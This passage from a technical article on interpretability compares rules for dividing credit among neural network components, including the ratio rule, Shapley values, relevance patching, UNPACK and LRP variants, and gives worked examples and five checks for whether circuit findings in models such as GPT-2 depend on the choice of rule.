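On its own, b outputs nothing because ReLU(−3) = 0. An analyst who credits each component with its output alone therefore discards b, even though removing b from the full neuron would raise the output from 2 to 5. The Shapley split keeps b but gives c a score just below the cutoff, even though removing c would halve the output.

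The cutoff causes some of this disagreement. If the analyst keeps the two credits with the largest absolute values, the ratio rule and the Shapley split both select a and b. If the analyst keeps the two highest signed credits, all three rules select a and c.

Differences between rules grow when credit passes through several layers. Suppose the neuron is the first in a chain of five. Each later neuron receives twice the previous output, plus −3 and 1 from other components, so each also outputs 2. At each later neuron, going backward, the ratio rule doubles the credit that stays on the chain, while the Shapley split multiplies it by 1.42. Component b ends up with −48 under the ratio rule and −6.7 under the Shapley split. The difference between the rules grows from a factor of 1.8 at one neuron to a factor of 7 across all five.

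Removing b would raise the final output from 2 to 50, as the ratio rule predicts, because every neuron would stay active. But removing a would switch off the whole chain and lower the output by only 2, while the ratio rule assigns 64 to a and the Shapley split assigns it 11.4.

The choice of rule can also determine whether a path is included in the circuit. Suppose the previous output is the −3 input at each neuron instead of the 4. The ratio rule then multiplies the path's credit by −1.5 at each step, and the Shapley split multiplies it by −0.83. After four steps, a credit of 1 becomes 5.1 under the ratio rule and 0.48 under the Shapley split, so a cutoff of 1 keeps the path only in the ratio rule's circuit.

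### Relevance patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. It replaces the component's activation with its value on another prompt and runs the rest of the model again. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often use attribution patching to estimate all the effects from one set of gradients. Relevance patching, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, uses the same formula with a different coefficient:

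score = (activation on the other prompt − actual activation) · ρ

In attribution patching, ρ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. In relevance patching, ρ comes from the rules of LRP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

| Operation | Rule in relevance patching | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Freeze the normalizer | used | used |
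| GELU or SiLU | Ratio rule | used | used |
| Linear map | Share in proportion to contributions | used | used |
| Gated product in the MLP | Half rule | no such product | used |
| Attention | Freeze the attention pattern | not used | not used |

The method's rules include freezing the attention pattern, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze it in their experiments, so credit still passes through it by ordinary gradients. For GPT-2 and Pythia, relevance patching therefore differs from attribution patching only in that it freezes the normalizers and, at GELU, uses the line through the origin instead of the tangent.

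They tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task, where the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the effects measured by activation patching. The value before the arrow is for attribution patching, and the value after it is for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
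|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.23 → 0.55 |
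| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.39 → 0.77 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching has a correlation of 0.006, while relevance patching reaches 0.956. The gains for attention outputs are mostly small, often because attribution patching already does well there. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching does slightly better than relevance patching on attention outputs. In Qwen2-7B, relevance patching improves every correlation, but none exceeds 0.63. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores are the right size.

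A frozen approximation can predict the effects of patching better than the exact gradient because the gradient is exact only for tiny changes, whereas patching can change an activation a lot. For example, if the input to a GELU neuron goes from −0.75 to 1, its output rises by 1.01. The tangent at −0.75 is almost flat and predicts a change of about 0.001, while the ratio rule, which uses a line through the origin, predicts 0.40. But if the input goes from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.11, and the tangent's prediction of 1.08 is much closer than the ratio rule's 0.84. The ratio rule's advantage therefore depends on the activations that occur in the model.

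Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the two changes in GPT-2 separately. The GELU rule may matter more, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization from GPT-2 did not improve attribution patching on this task. But removing it required retraining, which may have changed the model in other ways.

Testing rules separately can also understate their value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, report that freezing the normalizer and halving the credit at products together give considerably larger gains than either alone. This is plausible because each rule corrects an error that the other leaves in place. Freezing prevents much of the credit from cancelling at normalization, and halving prevents credit from doubling at every product.

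Edin and colleagues also identify a problem with gradients at the softmax, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same value. Lowering one score moves attention to the other position, so the output hardly changes and the gradient for each score is close to zero. Lowering both would change the output. The components that produced the queries and keys can therefore be left out of the circuit even though they jointly determine what the head copies.

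Edin and colleagues fix this by dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1 before computing the gradient of the softmax. If the scores are 5, 5 and 0 and the constant is 5, the attention weights in the gradient change from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The last position, which holds a different value, now has more influence, so the gradients no longer nearly cancel. They chose this rule because it approximated the effect of ablating several scores together, so it estimates something different from the effect of patching one component.

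### The same neurons scored in two ways

Other studies compared relevance patching with integrated gradients by testing each method's circuits in the original model. They usually measured faithfulness, which is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. A score of zero means the performance is the same as when every component is set to its average.

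Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have". With sparse autoencoder features as the nodes, relevance patching and integrated gradients found about equally faithful circuits, although integrated gradients took 10 steps. Relevance patching did better when the nodes were neurons. The type of node had a large effect under both methods. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

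Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a clearer difference between the methods in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 others. About 200 neurons chosen by relevance patching gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result, even with 10 backward passes.

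This comparison used the same nodes and the same test, but the scoring methods differ at several operations. Arora and colleagues freeze the normalizers, the sigmoid inside SiLU and the attention patterns, and halve the credit at products. Their version of integrated gradients instead averages the model's real gradients as one neuron moves from its value on a contrasting prompt to its actual value. The results therefore favour the freezing and halving rules as a set, not any one of them individually.

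The choice of nodes mattered more than the choice of scoring method. When both were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Relevance patching gave no improvement for sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, and that all 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 under both. The choice of rule would have made little difference to a researcher who tested several dozen candidates, but keeping only the top 18 by score could have produced a different circuit.

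Relevance patching also requires the analyst to choose which run supplies the frozen values. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the corrupted one. Suppose that in the three-component neuron, a writes 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt. The neuron's input then falls from 2 to −1, so the neuron is active only on the original prompt. Its output changes by 2, but the estimated effect of changing a is 3 with values frozen from the original run and 0 with values frozen from the corrupted run.

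### UNPACK

UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation. Each computes scores, turns them into selection weights and takes a weighted sum of values. In a head, softmax selects among source positions. In an MLP, the activation function sets the weight on each neuron's output vector. UNPACK holds the selection weights at their actual values and passes credit backward in two steps.

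1. It divides a component's credit among its source positions or neurons, according to how much each contributed in a chosen direction. For the components that write directly to the output, this is the direction of the target logit. Further back, it is the direction of the component's own output.
2. It divides the credit of each position or neuron among the earlier components that produced it. At a neuron this is the ratio rule applied to the neuron's input. At a head, a third of the credit goes to the query, a third to the key and a third to the value, and each third is then shared in proportion to the components' contributions.

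Although UNPACK freezes the attention weights, it still sends credit to the queries and keys, because each weight passes its credit to its own score unchanged. This caused enormous credits in earlier LRP methods, so UNPACK sets a minimum size for the denominators.

Chen and colleagues compared the resulting paths with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching in GPT-2 small. S-Inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries in every case, with a median rank of 1, but among the inputs to the keys in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with the original finding that these heads act through the queries.

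These ranks exclude heads in layer 0, the model's first layer. If they are included, the median rank of the S-Inhibition heads in the queries falls from 1 to 3. When credit through queries, keys and values is summed, one layer-0 head supplies 13.3% of the Name Movers' credit, compared with 1.5% for the strongest S-Inhibition head. On control prompts where no name repeats, the layer-0 head still supplies 13.6%, while the S-Inhibition head falls to 0.6%. A cutoff based on credit alone would therefore favour the layer-0 head, even though its contribution is not specific to the task.

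Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to every prompt. The splitting rule may also be partly responsible. It divides the score at each position without comparing it with the scores at other positions, so a component that raises every score equally can get credit without changing the attention pattern.

### Suppression of the repeated name

Chen and colleagues then compared how four methods represent the suppression of "Bob" in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The methods were UNPACK, AttnLRP, CP-LRP and Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method that measures how strongly each component's output contributes to the residual stream. Its scores are never negative and do not depend on the target token.

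The second "Bob" can get positive credit for predicting "Bob" simply because the model copies names. To separate copying from suppression, they used control prompts with three different names. There they measured the credit a name in the same slot gets for predicting itself, and the credit it gets for predicting one of the other names. The suppression index is

(credit for itself − credit of the second "Bob") / (credit for itself − credit for another name)

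It is 1 if suppression has removed all the credit due to copying and 0 if it has removed none. The other figures are percentages of the prompt's total positive credit.

| Method | Second "Bob" for "Bob" | Unrepeated name for itself | Unrepeated name for another | Suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | undefined |
| AttnLRP | 2.1 | 54.5 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
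| CP-LRP | 26.2 | 73.9 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| UNPACK | 7.3 | 23.9 | 8.7 | 1.09 |

The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP in the first column looks smaller in light of the controls. CP-LRP gives this slot more credit than AttnLRP does even when there is nothing to suppress, and the two indices are closer together than the raw figures are.

CP-LRP sends no credit through the attention pattern, but it still registers two thirds of the effect because the frozen pattern already reflects the suppression. The Name Movers attend less to "Bob", so they copy less from it. CP-LRP's scores capture this reduced copying but do not trace it back to the S-Inhibition heads.

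Chen and colleagues write that the comparison has no ground truth and that a higher index does not make a method better. But they argue that UNPACK's numbers have a definite meaning because they follow from two assumptions, the additive residual stream and the shared form of heads and MLPs. Those assumptions do not determine the equal thirds, which directly affect the index. The suppression path passes through the values of an S-Inhibition head and then the query of a Name Mover, so it keeps ⅓ × ⅓ of the credit. A direct copying path through a Name Mover's values keeps ⅓, so suppression gets one third of the weight of copying. AttnLRP's equal splits give the value ½ and the query ¼, so suppression gets one quarter of the weight of copying before the softmax rule changes the amount.

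A second test did not show which method is better. On 300 sentences, Chen and colleagues removed tokens in order of credit, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two probability curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, Information Flow Routes 0.084, AttnLRP 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049, while a random order scored −0.001. Information Flow Routes nearly tied for first even though it could not distinguish copying from position in the controls.

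The starting value of the backward pass had a much larger effect. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. When AttnLRP started from the raw logit, its scores were in the right order on only 6% of sentences. Subtracting the average logit raised this to 99%, without any change to the splitting rules.

### What UNPACK's ablations varied

One ablation changed only how UNPACK divides credit among positions and neurons. The alternative rule divides it by selection weight alone, which for a head is the attention weight. This matters most at the first position, which many heads attend to strongly but copy little from. On the indirect object task, the first position got 28.9% of the positive credit under the alternative rule and 18.8% under UNPACK's own rule, which bases the shares on what each position wrote. It was the highest-scoring token on 32% of prompts under the alternative rule and on none under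 UNPACK's. On ordinary text the two shares were closer, at 9.2% and 6.5%.

Another ablation varied the floor on denominators. When UNPACK shares credit among contributions rᵢ, the size of its denominator is the larger of

|Σ rᵢ| and β Σ |rᵢ|

with β = 0.8 by default. Without the floor, the area in the token-removal test fell to 0.002, and the ranking did no better than chance. For every β from 0.2 to 2, the area stayed between 0.045 and 0.060. Chen and colleagues conclude that the floor matters only in that it must be on.

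This holds for the token ranking, tested on 15 short prompts, but a circuit can be more sensitive. In the opening example, the contributions 4, −3 and 1 add up to 2, and their sizes add up to 8. With β = 0.2 the floor is 1.6, so it has no effect and the credits remain 4, −3 and 1. With β = 0.8 the denominator becomes 6.4 and the credits shrink to 1.25, −0.94 and 0.31. This leaves more than two thirds of the output uncredited, and the analyst keeps only a. At the default setting, the floor takes effect whenever contributions of the minority sign make up more than a tenth of the total size, a condition easily met in a residual stream that many components write to.

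Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, propose sharing credit at additions in proportion to absolute size. This would give the three components 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so again only a would stay in the circuit, and b would appear to support the neuron. Their method nevertheless matched AttnLRP on a vision transformer. Both scored 1.46 on a test that removed image patches in order of credit.

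Chen and colleagues did not vary the equal thirds, the frozen normalizer or the omission of biases. Their tests against ablation cannot show how these choices affect the circuit. Rank correlations within a layer were between 0.72 and 0.96, but the scores came from a stage before any credit was divided among query, key and value. Gong and colleagues did vary normalization in their study of backup heads. Freezing the mean as well as the normalizer only slightly lowered the chance of ranking a backup above another head, from 0.983 to 0.978.

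### LRP compared with removing tokens

AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ only in how they treat attention, so comparing them isolates the effect of that treatment. But both the split between attention weights and values and the softmax rule change, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tested CP-LRP and AttnLRP on versions of BERT trained to classify movie reviews. It compared the credit each method gave a token with the change in the predicted class's logit when only that token was masked. On SST, which consists of single sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which has much longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. The paper suggests that tokens in longer texts carry more overlapping information.

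A layer-by-layer version of the experiment switched only some layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's.

| Layers that use CP-LRP's treatment | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that freezing the pattern helps most in middle and late layers. The SST results fit this conclusion, but on IMDB freezing it in the early layers gave the larger gain, and changing only the last two layers made the correlation worse.

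Single removals are also an imperfect standard. When the experiment removed tokens cumulatively in order of credit on SST, the gap between the curves was 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. Ranking tokens by the measured effect of removing each one gave 0.78. On IMDB, where the test removed blocks of 16 tokens, this ranking scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. The effects of removing single tokens did not predict the effect of removing many together, which is what a circuit analysis usually does with components.

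The same paper also tested the linear attention network mentioned earlier, keeping the splitting rule and the function fixed and changing only the order in which the network multiplied queries, keys and values. AttnLRP's pixel credits for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Their correlations with the effect of removing single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical credits for both orders, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so giving the same credits for both orders did not guarantee accuracy.

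### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested AttnLRP, LRP with frozen attention patterns, and ALTI-Logit on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method, freezes attention patterns and normalizers but leaves each MLP's output whole. Every sentence has at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and its verb. The task was to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and a good explanation should point to the subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

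| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP with frozen patterns | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | not tested | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | not tested | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 |

The order reverses between model families. AttnLRP is the worst of the three on GPT-2 and clearly the best on Llama. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that Llama's gated MLPs contain products, so the two LRP variants differ there as well as in attention. But AttnLRP is also better on BERT, which has no gated MLPs.

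The comparison with ALTI-Logit is harder to interpret because ALTI-Logit also combines layers differently. On Llama, ALTI-Logit assigned a lot of credit to the marker at the start of the text, much as UNPACK did when it split credit according to attention weight alone.

A scoring error in such tests can change the results more than the choice of rule does. An earlier evaluation treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. On a measure based on the subject's rank, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 Small in that evaluation and 0.81 in the new one. On the same measure, the two LRP variants differed by 0.07 for this model.

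For BERT, AttnLRP does better on the subject test, while freezing the pattern does better on the test that removes single tokens from movie reviews. The two tests use different tasks and measure different things. A token can help the model locate the subject without being the subject. Removing that token may change the logits considerably, but ranking it highly doesn't improve a method's result on the subject test, and the method fails if two such tokens outrank the subject.

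## Checking whether a finding depends on the split

Tests of accuracy often cannot show which splitting rule is right, but an analyst can still find out whether a particular conclusion depends on the rule. Five checks help, in this order:

1. Add up the credits and compare the total with the output. A mismatch points to a coding error or an incomplete rule.
2. Measure the interaction before dividing it. Its size shows how much the rules have to disagree about.
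3. Repeat the analysis with another rule and another reference. Edges that disappear depend on those choices.
4. Release the frozen quantities one at a time. Any gap between the predicted and the actual change comes from what was frozen.
5. Rewrite the computation in an equivalent form. If the credits move, they depend on how the model is written as well as on what it computes.

### Adding up the credits

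Checking completeness at every layer is worthwhile because errors at two layers can cancel. A failed check can result from a dropped bias, a product counted twice or a missing tangent-line intercept. If the method freezes anything, the analyst should first replay the recorded values on the unchanged prompt. When Gong and colleagues did this with GPT-2's normalization statistics, they recovered the original logits to within 10⁻³.

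Checking that the parts sum to the output cannot favour one complete rule over another, because moving credit between parts leaves the total unchanged. In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) applied contextual decomposition to an LSTM, and the two portions summed to the logits with a relative error below 10⁻⁵. They warn that this figure does not capture errors in how the method divides credit between the chosen words and their interactions with other words. Changing the other words can change the credit for the chosen ones, even though that credit is supposed to describe the chosen words alone.

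### Second differences

Let F(T) be the output when only the parts in a set T are present and all others have their reference values. For two parts i and j outside T, the second difference is

δᵢⱼ(T) = F(T, i, j) − F(T, i) − F(T, j) + F(T)

When T is empty, the second difference is the interaction term between i and j. If the second difference is zero for every pair and every T, the output is a sum of separate effects. All complete rules that give each part its separate effect then give the same result, so the analyst can use the one that needs the least compute.

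The GELU neuron with parts 2 and −1 shows how much the reference matters. With zero as the reference, the interaction term is −0.954, and the first part gets 1.954 if it enters first but 1.000 if it enters second. Now suppose that the reference is a similar prompt on which the parts were 1.8 and −1.1. The second difference becomes

GELU(1) − GELU(0.9) − GELU(0.8) + GELU(0.7) = 0.007

The first part now gets 0.204 or 0.211 depending on the order, and the Shapley split and integrated gradients both give it 0.207, so the choice of rule hardly matters any more. However, the credits now account only for the 0.311 rise in output from the similar prompt, not the whole output of 0.841.

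MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use averages over a set of inputs as the reference. If a gate and a signal vary independently, the interaction in their product is the gate's deviation from its average times the signal's deviation from its average. For the earlier gate of 0.9 and signal of −0.5, with assumed averages of 0.8 and 0, the interaction is 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, compared with −0.45 for a zero reference. The signal's credit is then −0.45 if it receives the whole interaction and −0.425 if the interaction is split equally, compared with −0.45 and −0.225 for a zero reference.

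The same test works for activation patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compare its two versions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Noising puts a component's value from a second prompt into the original run and measures how much the output metric falls. Denoising puts the component's original value into the second prompt's run and measures how much the metric rises. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the rest of the model curves in between.

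Their measurements fit this result. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the indirect object task, the same model's correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

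Using similar prompts reduces the interaction partly by hiding some of the computation. When the names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition barely change. As a result, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, rank in the top 26 under noising. One of them ranks second when the other prompt has no repeated name.

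Interactions are also rare in some benchmarks for circuit discovery, which use transformers compiled from short programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A splitting rule's success on those models is therefore weak evidence that it divides interactions well.

### Decompositional interdependence

Saphra and Lopez had earlier proposed a relative measure of interaction for LSTMs, called decompositional interdependence. Let h(A) be the portion of the hidden state that contextual decomposition credits to a set of words A. For two separate sets A and B, the measure is

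DI(A, B) = ‖h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A and B)‖

The interaction is zero if the two sets contribute independently. Saphra and Lopez expected it to be higher for an idiom such as "piece of cake" than for "slice of cake", but they did not test idioms. In English text, the interaction between two words generally fell as they got farther apart in the sentence's grammatical tree, even among pairs equally far apart in the sentence. The interactions therefore contained information about grammar that a list of single-word scores would have hidden.

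For the GELU neuron with a zero reference, the same ratio is 0.954/0.841 = 1.13. The ratio ignores sign, so it cannot distinguish parts that duplicate each other from parts that work only in combination. In the LSTM version, h(A) also depends on a splitting rule. Computing a second difference from actual runs avoids this dependence.

### Ablating a whole group

Testing every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small for interactions would mean testing 10,296 pairs, since the model has 144 heads. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that needs fewer runs, in which a group of heads is ablated together and the effect is compared with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. For n heads, this takes n + 1 runs in addition to the run without ablation. A difference proves that some of the heads interact but does not show which ones. If the two numbers agree, either there are no interactions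 or the interactions cancel out.

Gong and colleagues made this comparison for the Name Mover heads and their eight backups on the indirect object task. The figures are decreases in the logit difference, which was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

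The first row looks nearly additive only because the backups still compensate. If we treat the Name Movers and the backups as the two parts, with both set to zero as the reference, the output to divide is 1.30. The Name Movers alone supply 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 and the backups alone supply 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, so the interaction term is 1.30 − 1.00 − 1.02 = −0.72.

| Rule | Name Movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
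| Fixed order, Name Movers first | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Fixed order, backups first | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Shapley split | 0.64 | 0.66 |

All three rules are complete, yet either group can appear more than three times as important as the other, so a claim that one group matters more would rest entirely on the choice of rule. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar excess for induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. Ablating a whole community of linked heads did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating its parts separately.

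Interactions can also reverse a group's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with their values on a prompt with three other names. Replacing the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads were replaced, so a single score for this group would hide the reversal.

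### Changing the rule and the reference

The third check requires at least two splitting rules that a critic could accept and two references, such as an average activation and the activation on a contrasting prompt. For a gated MLP, the rules could be the equal split and signal-takes-all. For attention, they could be a frozen pattern and a Shapley split among query, key and value. The parts, prompts and cutoff should stay the same throughout, since changing any of them can also change the circuit.

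In the earlier neuron with inputs 4, −3 and 1 from components a, b and c, three rules selected three different sets of edges, and only the edge from a was in all three. A researcher can be most confident in reporting edges that every rule selects, but these edges need not form a working circuit. In this example, keeping only the edge from a makes the neuron output 4 instead of 2.

An edge that disappears under a different split may still be real. For the indirect object task with three different names in the second prompt, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising ranked all nine heads that detect the repetition, or help to, in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one of them there. Denoising restores a head's original output while the rest of the model processes three different names, and the later heads then make little use of it. Conversely, one Name Mover ranked first under denoising,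 with an effect of 2.575, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.294. The report should state which choice removed an edge, because that can indicate what the component depends on.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) similarly distinguishes patching a component with its value on another input from setting its contribution to zero. The two effects differed clearly in all five of its test cases, and the paper treats them as answers to different questions rather than two estimates of one quantity.

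Some findings hold when the reference changes. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of backup heads with four replacement values: zero, the average, a value from another prompt or position, and random noise with matching statistics. The probability that a backup ranked above another head stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. When they instead ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, this probability ranged from 0.603 to 0.753.

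### Releasing what was frozen

In the fourth check, the analyst first removes a part while keeping all frozen values fixed. If the code is correct, the resulting change should equal the part's credit. The analyst then repeats the removal, letting only the attention patterns respond, then only the normalizers, then only the activation functions, and finally everything.

The small attention head used earlier, with a query of 1, keys of 2 and 0, and values of 1 and 0, outputs 0.881. Setting the query to zero lowers the output to 0.5 if the attention pattern is recomputed, but doesn't change it if the pattern is frozen. The query's entire effect of 0.381 therefore passes through the pattern.

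The three Name Movers in GPT-2 small directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. A frozen split therefore predicts that removing them lowers the logit difference by 2.52, but Gong and colleagues measured a fall of only 0.28. The eight documented backup heads increased their direct contribution by 1.11, and the other 133 heads increased theirs by 1.17, more than half of the total increase.

Gong and colleagues also removed the Name Movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups' increased contribution would suggest. Other components may have responded differently when the backups were held fixed. The effect of releasing one frozen quantity can thus depend on which others are already free. It helps to test each quantity twice, once by releasing it in an otherwise frozen run and once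 by freezing it in an otherwise free run.

### Rewriting the computation

The last check needs two forms of the model that give the same output for every input. To make the second form, an analyst can regroup a product, multiply a signal by ten and divide the next weights by ten, or replace a number x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x.

This last rewrite changes the credits under some rules but not others. The original form is linear, so the parts 4, −3 and 1 each get their own value as credit. The ratio rule and the Shapley split still give these credits after the rewrite. The softmax shares in DePass change them to 1.90, 0.00 and 0.09, so the −3 part, which lowers the result, loses its negative credit.

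Xiong and colleagues made this check stricter when they compared their two coordinate systems. They kept the layers before and after the rewritten step identical and started with the same credit at the output, so any difference between the credits at the original input had to come from the rewritten step.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients automatically pass this check when applied to the whole network, because they depend only on the function it computes. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a method is accurate, as the linear attention network showed. A rule that fails can still describe one implementation, as long as the analyst states which implementation the credits belong to.

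### When to report the interaction separately

The analyst should report an interaction as its own term if reassigning it from one part to another would change a ranking, move an edge across the cutoff, or change the sign of an effect. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a backup head whose effect on the logit difference was −0.36 with the Name Movers present and 0.24 without them.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give a complete way to report such terms. The analyst chooses a maximum group size k. With k = 2, each part gets what it produces alone. Each pair gets its second difference averaged over all orders of adding the parts, with T containing the parts that come before both members of the pair. For n parts, this average is

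(2/n) Σ_T δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. With k = 1, the method reduces to the ordinary Shapley value.

An older method, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single parts and adds pair terms. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that this index is no longer complete once it includes groups of two or more. The table shows the results of both methods for the neuron with inputs 4, −3 and 1, whose output is 2.

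| Term | All interactions listed | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | Shapley interaction index, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −1.67 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| a with b | −3 | −2.67 | −2.50 |
| a with c | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| b with c | −1 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| a, b and c together | 1 | not listed | not listed |
| Total | 2 | 2 | −0.50 |

The separate terms help explain why the rules disagreed about b, because they show that its whole effect comes from interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index divides the three-way term equally among the three pairs, so its pair terms can still mix two-way and three-way interactions.

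An extreme case is the exclusive-or of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, so the whole effect is a three-way interaction. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that the Shapley interaction index nevertheless gives each pair ¼ or −¼. They list Shapley-Taylor among the indices that give each pair zero. This is true for k = 3, but for k = 2 its formula gives each pair a third of the three-way effect.

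Aghilar and colleagues instead describe each part by three gains: its gain alone, its smallest gain in any context and its largest. Component a in the neuron has a gain of 4 alone, and its gain ranges from 1 to 4 across contexts. These numbers are easy to read, but calculating them exactly requires all 2ⁿ subsets of the parts. They did this for ten heads in GPT-2.

A list of the interactions themselves soon becomes too long to read. The 26 heads in the indirect object circuit have 351 terms up to pairs, 2,951 up to triples and about 67 million in total. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that raising k makes the index less reductive but the explanation longer.

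A single edge that joins several components can shorten the list. It suits a query feature and a key feature that raise an attention score only together, and groups of components with a consistent relationship. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs of heads, each with an S-Inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it. In every pair, ablating either head reduced the other's effect, so one edge between the two groups can summarise all 36 pairs if the report also gives the range of values (0.004 to 0.503).

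Sivill and Flach form such groups automatically. Their algorithm tests one variable against all the others together. If the interaction exceeds a threshold, the algorithm repeatedly halves the set of other variables until it finds the ones responsible, then groups them with the first variable. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of variables. In a transformer, nearly all components interact a little, so a low threshold would merge most of them into one group.

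Zheng and colleagues define a score for a group chosen in advance. The score includes only interactions that involve every member of the group, and the group receives a share of each interaction in proportion to its size. If this score differs greatly from the sum of the members' Shapley values, treating the group as one unit hides much of what its members do separately.

### Ranking still needs one number

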